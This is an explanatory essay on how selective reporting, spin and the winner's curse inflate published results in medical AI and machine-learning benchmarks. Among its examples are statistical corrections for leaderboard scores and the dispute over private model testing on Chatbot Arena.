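Medical imaging papers often print neutral results in bold as wins instead of leaving them out. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) analysed 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference, some on classifying scans and the rest on segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour. More than 80% claimed that the new method was the best, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically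 significant. In classification, the median lead was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical lead was equivalent to five images.

For each paper with enough data, the team estimated the probability that the winning method was no better than the runner-up. This probability depends on the size of the lead, the size of the test set and how often the two methods succeed on the same images. Papers rarely report that overlap, so the team estimated it from other datasets. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. A claim with a 6% chance of being false is still very likely true, but the probability was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers, which is more worrying.

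Authors can also avoid reporting an unfavourable comparison by leaving a stronger method out of the table. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) reviews papers that use the public DEAP dataset to recognise emotions. Only 4 of 21 papers acknowledged published results better than their own.

### Spin in medical prediction models

Dhiman and colleagues reviewed 62 cancer studies and found 15 whose results did not match their methods sections. Thirteen of the 15 had added analyses that the methods section did not mention, and only two had left out planned models. Those two are about 3% of the 62 studies, but this is a minimum, because none of the studies had a protocol to check against.

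Spin was much more common. In 35 of the 62 studies (56%), the authors used words such as "superior" or "accurate" without enough evidence. Thirty-two studies compared their model with models published by other researchers. The authors said theirs was better in 19 of these, were unclear in 13, and never said it was worse. Only one of the 32 studies formally tested its model against a published one, and the rest relied on scores copied from the original papers.

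*Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2023) covered 152 studies from all areas of medicine. In 21 abstracts, the researchers recommended their model for daily practice, but 20 of those models had never been externally validated, meaning tested on patients from outside the data used to build them. Several researchers worked on both reviews, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first. Both reviews measure overclaiming, which is easier to see than omission, and neither shows how many models performed badly and were never published.

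### Gaps in the published scores

Missing results can also distort the overall pattern of published scores. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) used software to collect 306,888 AUC values from medical abstracts. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Researchers often call a model "good" or "excellent" once it passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, although these thresholds have no scientific basis.

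Without selection, the number of models at each score should rise and fall smoothly. White and colleagues instead found too many scores just above the three thresholds and too few just below. The excess was thousands of results out of about 214,000, excluding the limits of confidence intervals. Researchers may have reanalysed their data until they passed a threshold, or tried several models and reported the best. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results, so journals' preference for positive results can't fully explain it. The collection includes traditional statistical models as well as machine learning, and it can't show how many scores are missing far below a threshold.

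Another oddity is that reported accuracy in some fields falls as studies get larger. A properly trained model should do better with more data, or at least no worse. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, explain the decline by a combination of publication bias and overfitting, in which researchers tune a model too closely to the data they have. In their model, a study with a sample size of n finds an accuracy of

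y = A + αnᵝ + w

where A is the best accuracy the field could reach with unlimited data. Since α and β are negative, accuracy climbs towards A as n grows. The last term, w, is random error. Its spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does its average, which represents overfitting. A team publishes only if y is above some threshold.

The threshold alone can produce the decline, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the true accuracy is 75% at every sample size, that nobody overfits, and that teams publish only results above 80%. With 25 people per study, the error has a standard deviation of about 10 points. About 31% of teams pass the threshold, and their average published accuracy is 86%. With 400 people per study, the standard deviation is 2.5 points, only about 2% of teams pass, and the average published accuracy is 81%. The larger studies publish lower accuracies because their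 random errors are smaller.

Saidi and colleagues fitted their model to published studies that diagnose brain disorders from scans, then compared the estimated limits with later large studies.

| Disorder | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later large study | Sample size of that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
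| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The estimates for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia are consistent with the later studies, but the estimate for autism still looks too optimistic. The method also assumes that all the studies in a field follow a single learning curve. Larger studies may include more varied patients who are harder to classify, which would lower accuracy even without publication bias. So the decline in accuracy as studies get larger is weaker evidence of missing results than the jumps at White and colleagues' thresholds, which are hard to explain without selective reporting.

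### Evidence that points the other way

The null result on computing costs in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* does not contradict the natural experiment on fluids, because the two studies tested different things. McGreivy and Hakim tested whether authors omit speed when their method is slow. The 1,122 comparisons show only whether authors omit computing costs when their method is less accurate. This test would not detect omissions by authors whose methods are accurate but have high computing costs, and those authors have the strongest motive to leave the costs out.

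The sample also leaves out the papers most likely to have omitted unfavourable results. To be included, a paper had to give some indication of cost, if only in words, so the test can't detect selective reporting in papers that said nothing about cost. The team screened 880 papers and kept 268.

The same data show that scientists do publish many unfavourable results. In about a third of the comparisons, AI performed worse than the method it might replace, and in 19% it did no better and required more resources. These rates count comparisons rather than papers, and one paper may report several networks that lose alongside one that wins. Some authors may also have been comparing existing methods without favouring any of them. Even with these caveats, the finding that 5% of fluid papers report a loss can't be generalised to all of science.

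The review *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, November 2026) is closer to work on language models. It covers 2,289 studies of routing, in which a system decides which part of a model, which of several models, or which AI agent should handle each input. It compares papers from named journals and conferences with preprints, which authors post online without peer review. If reviewers and editors prefer favourable results, the journal and conference papers should report them more often.

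Journal and conference papers reported better quality than their baseline slightly more often than preprints did (78.8% against 73.5%). After adjustment for year and type of routing, their odds of doing so were 1.33 times as high (95% interval 1.08 to 1.63). There was no detectable difference for computing cost or response time. Mai and colleagues consider the quality gap consistent with publication bias, but it could arise because better papers are more likely to be accepted. The comparison also can't detect selection that happens before a paper is written, because failed ideas that were never written up are in neither group.

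Nearly half of the studies (47.5%) reported at least one outcome that was mixed or worse than the baseline. That share is far higher than McGreivy and Hakim found, although it counts any outcome and not just the headline comparison.

But Mai and colleagues also judged 27% of the studies that made an empirical comparison to be at high risk of bias from incomplete reporting of outcomes. In 397 of them, the authors added computation or claimed efficiency but didn't report efficiency results, and in 184 they reported results only for selected settings. Authors also left out the amount of computation more often when it was likely to be unfavourable. Systems that blend the outputs of many components tend to need more computation than those that pick one or a few. Authors didn't report computation in 47% of the studies of blending and 19% of the studies of picking. As with PINNs, this could mean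 that authors hide a weakness or that they don't consider it relevant. Mai and colleagues accept that part of the pattern may reflect what each group of researchers chooses to measure.

### How far do these findings apply to language models?

The 79% rate of weak baselines probably does not carry over to language models. McGreivy and Hakim attribute it partly to conditions in their field, where machine-learning researchers often know little about numerical solvers and solver experts publish few benchmarks. Researchers usually compare a language model with others whose scores on the same benchmarks are public, so an unfairly weak baseline is easier to notice. Even so, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found incorrect baseline scores in the reasoning papers they examined.

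The habit of leaving out losses is more likely to carry over to other subfields. McGreivy and Hakim attribute it mainly to two common features of research: authors make many choices after seeing their results, and favourable results bring publication, citations and jobs. The routing studies support this to some extent, since many of them test language models on standard benchmarks and more than a quarter have serious gaps in their reporting. But routing and fluid-simulation papers differ greatly in how openly they report unfavourable results, which suggests that rates vary widely even within machine learning and that a percentage from one subfield is not a reliable estimate for another.

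There is little evidence on language models themselves. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of how design choices affect a model's performance, includes a check for publication bias that corrects for the tendency of noisy results to look large and attract attention. After the correction, the estimated effects of architectural choices were small or close to zero. The check can't correct for models that performed badly and were never reported. The study calls these "inherently unobservable", and only their developers know how many there are.

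## How much can reporting only the best result inflate a score?

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, tests each on the same 500 tasks and publishes only the highest score. If each variant would solve 75% of such tasks in the long run, the published score will average about 78%, with the extra three points due to luck.

### The best of ten equal variants

If a variant's true accuracy is 75%, the standard error of its score on 500 tasks is √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or 1.9 percentage points (about ten tasks). A single score is as likely to be too low as too high, so a developer who tests one variant and publishes the score regardless of the result does not, on average, overstate its accuracy.

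The higher of two variants' scores is above their average by half the gap between them. Two independent scores typically differ by 1.13 standard errors, so the higher one is on average 0.56 standard errors, or 1.1 points, too high.

A single variant scores less than 1.5 standard errors above its true accuracy 93.3% of the time. With ten variants, all of them do so only about half the time, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. The best of ten therefore has about an even chance of scoring more than 1.5 standard errors too high. On average, its score is 1.54 standard errors, or 3.0 points, too high.

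| Variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, if errors are independent | In points, if errors correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

The table includes 27 variants because Meta privately tested that many before one release. Each extra variant inflates the score by less than the one before, and going from 10 to 100 adds less than two points. Halving the inflation takes a benchmark with four times as many tasks.

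The last column is smaller because variants of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. If the 500 tasks happen to suit the whole family, all ten scores rise together. Choosing the best of the ten doesn't exploit this shared luck, which lowers the scores as often as it raises them. A correlation of 0.9 means that 90% of the variance is shared and 10% belongs to each variant alone. The standard deviation of each variant's own luck is therefore √0.1, or about 0.32, times the full standard error, and the excess shrinks by the same factor.

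These figures assume that the variants are equally good, that their errors follow a bell curve, and that noise comes only from which tasks the benchmark contains. That last assumption often fails when an AI judge does the scoring. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges rate 141 answers on a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, a part that adding more test questions does not reduce. In that test and one on political content, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small. Even on MMLU, a knowledge test scored with an answer key, average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt.

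If the developer scores every variant with the same judge and prompt, much of this extra noise is shared and cancels when the variants are compared. The noise can add to the inflation when the developer also picks the judge or prompt, because each combination is another chance at a high score.

### A lucky score or a better variant?

Picking the best of several variants is also how developers make real progress, because the variants usually differ in ability. Suppose the true accuracies of the ten vary with a standard deviation of one point, and their measurement errors are independent. The winner's score will be about 3.4 points above the average variant's true accuracy, but its true accuracy will be only about 0.7 points above that average. If the true accuracies vary by three points instead, the winner will score about 5.5 points above average and be 3.9 points better. The developer is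 right to release the winner in both cases, but it is a mistake to publish the score used to select it as an estimate of its accuracy.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated the smallest version of this contest, with two models whose true accuracies were 50.0% and 50.5% and a test of 500 tasks. The winning score averaged 51.5%, while the winner's true accuracy averaged 50.3%. The worse model won 43% of the time. When they widened the true gap to ten points, the better model almost always won, so luck no longer decided the result and the inflation nearly disappeared.

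Published scores rarely let anyone separate luck from ability in this way. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare it. It compared each model's reported score on a standard collection of tests with the scores the model got under a range of plausible instructions. Most reported scores were above the median. This would happen if developers tried several instructions and reported the best, a practice the paper calls "prompt hacking", though it adds that a developer may do this without meaning to game the benchmark. But some developers' instructions may also suit their models better on new tasks, so part of the gap may reflect real ability.

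A developer can separate luck from real improvement by choosing a variant on one set of tasks and then scoring it once on another. On average, only the real part of the variant's lead remains on the second set.

### How many hidden tries can a lead survive?

Someone who sees a model in first place usually doesn't know how many variants its developer tried or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand, rather than trying to correct the score. Rosenthal similarly calculated how many hidden studies a published finding could withstand.

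In their model, a developer privately scores k variants and submits the best, and a leaderboard shows its lead over a rival. The claim under test is that at least one of the k variants is truly better than the rival. Yang and Chen start from the case that makes a false claim most likely, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The chance that the best of them still shows a lead larger than m is

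P = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))ᵏ]

The scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. G is the luck that all k leads share, including any bad luck the rival had. Once G is fixed, each variant's remaining luck is independent of the others', so the chance that all k leads stay below m is the chance for one lead raised to the kth power, as in the calculation with 0.933¹⁰.

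For a single submission, a lead is significant on a one-sided test at the 5% level if its z-score is above 1.64. With 27 independent tries, the threshold rises to 2.9. The table shows the threshold for 27 correlated variants, assuming each variant's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's.

| Correlation between variants | z needed with 27 variants | Independent tries with the same threshold |
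|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

The 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, because a near-copy of another variant gives the developer little new chance of a lucky score. If all 27 were identical, they would count as one try.

Outsiders know neither k nor ρ, so Yang and Chen report a sensitivity curve. For each assumed minimum correlation between variants, it gives the largest number of hidden variants at which a lead would still be significant. They applied it to the top model on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. The model's lead had a z of 2.61. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimated noise and in the model's correlation with its rival, they found that the lead would remain significant with 8 hidden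 variants if every pair correlated at 0.56 or more, 11 at 0.71, and 30 at 0.86. With 27 hidden variants, every pair would have to correlate at about 0.85 or more. A stress test that also let the variants differ in how noisy their scores were, and in how closely those scores tracked the rival's, raised the required correlation to about 0.94. The curve does not estimate how many variants the developer tested, and Yang and Chen do not claim that any were hidden.

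Most leads between adjacent models on that leaderboard were too small to show that the higher model was better, even if no developer had tested hidden variants. Yang and Chen checked all 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it. Only three had statistical support (z above 1.64) before any correction for selection, and the median z was 0.17. Neighbours on a list of 395 models are bound to be close, and the leaderboard may still separate models that are far apart.

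### Which correlation matters?

The correlation of 0.9 in the first table matches a measurement by Yang and Chen, who trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested each on two benchmarks. When they pooled all the answers, the typical correlation between two variants was 0.90.

That figure does not apply to a leaderboard that averages benchmark scores. MMLU has 14,042 questions and GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, has 1,319, but each counts for half of the average. Because GSM8K is smaller, its score is much noisier, and it produced 91% of the variance in the average. The variants' answers to its questions correlated at only 0.40, and their average scores correlated at 0.46. With a correlation of 0.46, selection in the 500-task example would inflate the best of ten scores by about 2.2 points rather than 0.9, and the best of 27 by about 2.8.

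The answer changes again if the benchmark's subjects, and not just its questions, could have been different. When Yang and Chen treated the choice of MMLU's 57 subjects as random, the correlation between the variants' average scores was much higher, at 0.92. Both calculations are valid, but the lower correlation applies to new questions on the same subjects and the higher one to a new mix of subjects.

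The correlation between variants in one model family can't be assumed to hold for another. In 12 families of public models, the average correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and a private family might fall outside that range. The curve also requires the lowest correlation between any two variants rather than the average, because a single unusual variant gives the developer an extra chance of a high score even if the rest are nearly identical.

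### When the developer learns from the test

Yang and Chen's model also assumes that the set of variants was fixed before anyone saw the scores. But developers often test a prompt, see which questions it gets wrong, rewrite it and test again, and software can now automate this loop. Each new candidate builds on what worked for those particular questions, so its score can be too high even before anyone chooses the best one. Yang and Chen state that their guarantee does not cover this case.

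Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, address part of the problem. They distinguish the winning prompt's score on the questions used to find it from the score to expect if someone reran the search and used the result on new questions. To estimate the second score, they freeze a shortlist of candidates after the search and repeatedly split a separate pool of questions at random. In each split, they use one part to set a weight for each candidate and the other to score the weighted mixture. In their experiments with eleven open models, reporting the winner's score could change whether a tuned prompt appeared better than the default.

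In the main experiments, the method gives a candidate five points ahead of another only about 5% more weight. The result is close to a plain average of the shortlist, so if one candidate is truly better than the others, the method will tend to understate what a developer gains by using that candidate. The guarantee also takes the frozen shortlist as given, so it doesn't describe how the search would turn out if someone ran it again.

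### The winner's curse with every score published

Scores at the top of a leaderboard tend to be too high even if nobody hides any results. Suppose ten companies each build one model with a true accuracy of 75%, and all publish their scores. The top score will average 78% if the errors are independent. The calculation is the same as for one developer who tests ten variants and reports only the best, except that here the top score is selected by ranking the published results.

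This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. On a leaderboard it affects more than the winner, because only luck separates the high scores from the low ones among models of equal ability. Reporting every result shows readers how many models competed, but the top score still needs to be corrected for luck.

Xu and colleagues estimate that correction by resampling. They start with a table of which models solved which tasks, and repeat these steps 5,000 times:

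1. Draw a random sample of tasks from the benchmark, allowing repeats. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, the sample has 268.
2. Rank the models by their scores on the sample.
3. Take the model in first place and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.

The average difference measures how much a model gains by happening to come first. A sample of 268 tasks is noisier than the full 500, so they multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, and subtract the result from the published top score. The same steps give a correction for every other rank. Each draw includes every model's result on a task, which preserves the models' tendency to fail on the same tasks.

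The samples are smaller than the benchmark because larger samples would preserve too much of the chance difference between models' scores. If two equally good models happen to score 77% and 78%, the higher-scoring model would come out ahead too often in samples of 500. Smaller samples add enough noise to obscure chance differences, but samples that are too small also obscure real ones.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to the February 2026 leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems. The leaderboard had 173 entries, each a model combined with a scaffold. Two entries, both using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first place at 79.2%. The correction lowers their scores to 78.3%.

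If all 173 entries had been equally good and independent, the top score would have been nearly 5 points too high. The estimate is only 0.9 points because most entries are clearly worse than the leaders and strong models tend to solve the same problems.

The order at the top is less certain than it appears from the scores. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues grouped entries with overlapping plausible ranks into tiers. They used ranges that contain 80% of each entry's simulated ranks, which put 13 of the 173 entries in the top tier. With 95% ranges, the top tier grows to 24.

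During 2025 the record on this benchmark rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four problems. Seven of the 13 gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This is a good reason to distrust a headline about any one of those seven, but they may still reflect real improvements. The previous record usually included some luck too, so part of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. The 0.9-point estimate also comes from the 2026 leaderboard, whose leaders differed from those of early 2025.

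Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. Small benchmarks had the largest corrections. On a 50-task test of instruction following, the top score fell from 86.8% to 82.9%, and 19 of 81 models shared the top tier. WildBench, with 988 tasks, had the smallest correction.

### How well does the correction work?

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points before correction, and the average error fell to 0.73 points after it. Part of the original error came from using only half the tasks, which increases the winner's curse by a factor of about √2.

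The correction is better at removing the average bias than at correcting individual scores. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. A corrected score of 78.3% could still easily be off by a point or two.

The method can also overcorrect. In the simulation of two models ten points apart, it subtracted about 0.2 points even though there was almost no inflation to remove. The proof behind the method assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. Xu and colleagues present this assumption as an idealisation. The method is least reliable when real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

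The proof also assumes that the tasks are independent random draws, but those in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. When the team resampled whole projects, the correction for first place hardly changed (1.16 points against 1.12, before averaging over the tie).

The method's larger limitation is that it takes each entry's results as given, so it does not correct for private variants, training on the test problems, or developers adjusting their agents after each submission. If an entry is the best of ten private attempts, the inflation from that selection adds to the 0.9 points.

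### Choosing among datasets

The same arithmetic applies when authors choose which datasets to report, rather than which variants. Komiyama and Maehara model a new method's improvement on each dataset as a random draw from a bell curve centred on the method's average improvement over all datasets. If that average is zero, a test at the 5% level will give a false win on one dataset in twenty. An author who can choose one result from N datasets will find a false win with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 40% for ten datasets and 92% for fifty.

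Komiyama and Maehara proved that requiring authors to report more datasets can make false claims of improvement more likely. Suppose a method gives no real improvement, and an author reports the best third of the available datasets. The average improvement on those datasets will be about 1.1 standard deviations above zero, however many there are. The average needed for significance is 1.64/√n, where n is the number of datasets reported. This threshold is 0.52 for 10 datasets out of 30 and 0.16 for 100 out of 300. Because the boost from selection stays the same while the threshold falls, a false claim becomes almost certain. This holds for any share below a half, if the number of datasets is large enough.

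They then tried it on 66 real datasets, comparing logistic regression with a newer method based on decision trees. The newer method was better on most of them. By reporting only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, they could make it look better instead, with a p-value of 0.0026. An imaginary inspector who compared those five with five datasets drawn at random from the 66 could detect the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. A real inspector would need to know which collection the author had chosen from.

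The model fits some fields better than others. It treats datasets as interchangeable draws whose results vary equally, but real datasets often come in groups, such as several recordings from the same kind of sensor. A method that does well on one dataset in a group may do well on the rest.

Choosing which datasets to report differs from picking a lucky score because the reported results can be repeatable. *The UCR Time Series Archive* describes a vacuous method that deletes the first quarter of every sequence before comparing it with others. Anyone who reruns it on the 20 chosen datasets will get the same winning scores. Over the full 85 datasets, it won by at least one point on 19 and tied or lost on 66. On one set of medical images, accuracy fell by 23 points. Fresh data from the 20 chosen sources might not expose the problem, since the deletion may help on some of them, but reporting only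 those 20 falsely implies that it helps in general.

In forecasting, Roque and colleagues found that reporting more datasets makes selective reporting less effective. By choosing three datasets, they could make 54% of their 13 methods look the best and 92% look like one of the top three. Going from three datasets to six cut the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40%. This differs from Komiyama and Maehara's result because Roque and colleagues had a fixed collection of 13 datasets, so reporting more of them left fewer to leave out. In Komiyama and Maehara's model, the collection grows along with the number reported, so the author can always leave out the same share.

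A neural network called TCN ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and it could come first even in a comparison on six datasets if they were chosen to favor it. ETS, an older statistical method, ranked much more consistently and had one of the two best median ranks over the full collection.

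## Did private testing distort the Chatbot Arena leaderboard?

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, soon became one of the industry's most influential leaderboards, and is now called Arena. Developers can test several unreleased models there at a time, under codenames, and see the results before choosing which one to release. In 2025 a team led by researchers at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, argued that this practice had distorted the rankings. Arena replied that private testing had barely affected the scores.

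### How votes become scores

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The Arena calls this a battle. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each AI model a positive number, π, for its strength, and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

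P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two battles in three. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

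### What the audit found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several data sources covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers (the companies and laboratories that submit models). To find private variants, they scraped about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories. According to the abstract of its final version, published at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, the provider with 27 variants then released one model publicly, and it ranked second on the leaderboard.

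Singh and colleagues suspect the practice began earlier. In November 2024 a Google model took first place, an OpenAI model replaced it six days later, and another Google model regained the lead the next day. They consider such quick reversals unlikely unless providers were testing several variants at once. This is weak evidence, since a company could also have had an improved model ready to release.

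The authors disclose that some of them had submitted Cohere's models to the Arena. They say they began investigating after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its proprietary rivals. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their interpretation carefully, but the Arena did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply.

Singh and colleagues couldn't recover the private variants' final scores, so their audit doesn't show how much Meta gained by choosing among them. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation and a small live test.

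### How much of the gain was luck?

The simulated variants' true scores varied around an average of 1200. The May 2025 version of the paper gives the gain from picking the best variant as about 100 points with ten variants in one passage, and about 50 points with 20 variants in another. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants should increase the gain. The gain also depends on the spread the team assumed for the variants' scores, and the two figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points.

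In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena objected to this dependence on the assumed spread. It correctly argued that the simulated gain can't be used to estimate what happened on the leaderboard. It also criticized the simulation for drawing scores directly from a bell curve without modelling any votes. That criticism may apply only to an earlier version, since the May text describes simulating battles and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to them.

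The Arena ran its own simulation, based on real Arena data, in which a provider submits many identical models and keeps the highest score. Any gain is then pure luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives the result as about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The technical note also gives a general rule for this bias:

bias ≈ C√(log M/n)

Here M is the number of variants, n is the number of votes each one receives, and C is a constant. Quadrupling the votes halves the bias, just as quadrupling the number of tasks in a benchmark does.

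A rough calculation supports the Arena's figure. If a model wins half of 3,000 battles against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its win rate is about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 points on the Arena's scale. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good models would score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. Ties reduce the noise and bring this estimate closer to 11 points. Different users judge each variant on different prompts, so the variants' errors are probably nearly independent, unlike those of variants that take the same fixed test.

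But the bias would be larger with fewer votes. According to its reply, the Arena used to list privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of testing. By the Arena's rule, the bias at 2,000 votes would be about 13 points for the best of 50 identical models and about 12 for the best of 27. At 1,000 votes, the minimum in the Arena's 2026 policy, it would be about 19 points for the best of 50 and about 17 for the best of 27.

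The Arena's strongest argument is that this bias fades, because people keep voting after a model's release. Suppose a model's score is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes. If the Arena pools all the votes, 3,000 fresh votes will cut the expected excess to 5 points, and 27,000 will cut it to 1 point. But a company gets most of the publicity from its ranking at launch, when the score depends most on votes from the private test.

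### Two live tests

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The team called this difference a conservative estimate of what a provider can gain from multiple submissions.

The Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. The intervals extended about 20 points either way. If they were 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The test was therefore not evidence of anything unusual about the Arena.

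However, a provider can exploit ordinary noise. With a standard error of 11 points, publishing the higher of two scores adds about 6 points on average. The gap between the identical copies also shows that this part of the leaderboard was crowded. Four models were in a 17-point range, so a 10-point bias could lift a model past two or three others. A bias can therefore change a model's rank even if it barely changes the model's chance of winning a battle.

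The other test compared two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both did well in Cohere's internal tests, and each was slightly better on some benchmarks. On the Arena they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their confidence intervals overlapped slightly, but the gap was about 2.2 times its standard error, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Voters probably did prefer one variant to the other. The size of the gap is less certain, because Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "extreme ends" of those the models obtained.

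### When one variant really is better

Singh and colleagues prove that the best of several variants will on average score higher than a single submission. But this would be true even if every score were perfectly accurate, as long as the variants differed in quality. The proof therefore doesn't establish how much of a provider's benefit from testing several variants is luck.

If the variants differ a lot, most of the gain from choosing the top scorer is real, as it is on a fixed benchmark. Suppose a provider tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 6. The winner will score about 42 points above the average variant, and about 38 of those points will reflect a real advantage with Arena voters.

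The Arena does not consider this advantage a distortion. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, it argues that helping providers select the best model is "part of a benchmark's job". For someone choosing between models available now, this is a good argument. If a company tests ten variants and releases the one voters truly prefer, that model deserves its higher score.

The ranking is less reliable for comparing developers. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, company A's models are slightly worse on average than company B's, but A ranks higher because it tests several variants and publishes the best, while B submits only one. A's published model may well be better than B's, but B might have had a better one if it had tested as many variants.

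A variant can also please Arena voters without being better at other work. Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. If a provider picks the variant whose style suits voters, more votes will confirm its lead, because voters do prefer that style.

Private testing also gives providers data for this kind of tuning. Cohere collected 5.9% of the Arena's prompts when it had one variant on the site and 19.4% when it had three. Prompts also recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

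Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model to find out how useful such data is. They tested each against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and on the knowledge test MMLU.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

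The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test on which an AI judge chooses the winners, so the result does not show that a model's Arena score would rise in the same way. The objection is sound. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models need not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts. The experiment still suggests that a model can improve substantially on Arena-style questions without gaining general knowledge.

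### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 people discovered that the model Meta had entered on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one it had released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) on 8 April, the Arena described the entry as a version customised "to optimize for human preference". It said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". The Arena released more than 2,000 of the battle results, added the publicly downloadable version, and promised to update its policies.

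More votes on the experimental version would not have solved this problem, because they would only have made its score a more accurate measure of a model that people couldn't download. When Singh and colleagues published their paper three weeks after this episode, the Arena said in its defence that it only publishes scores for the model that a provider releases. But its statement on Maverick shows that it hadn't always managed to enforce that rule.

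Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results (quoted in Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*, citing a January 2026 Ars Technica report). This fits what happened on the Arena, but the quoted remarks don't mention private testing, so they are not evidence that Meta picked the luckiest of its 27 variants.

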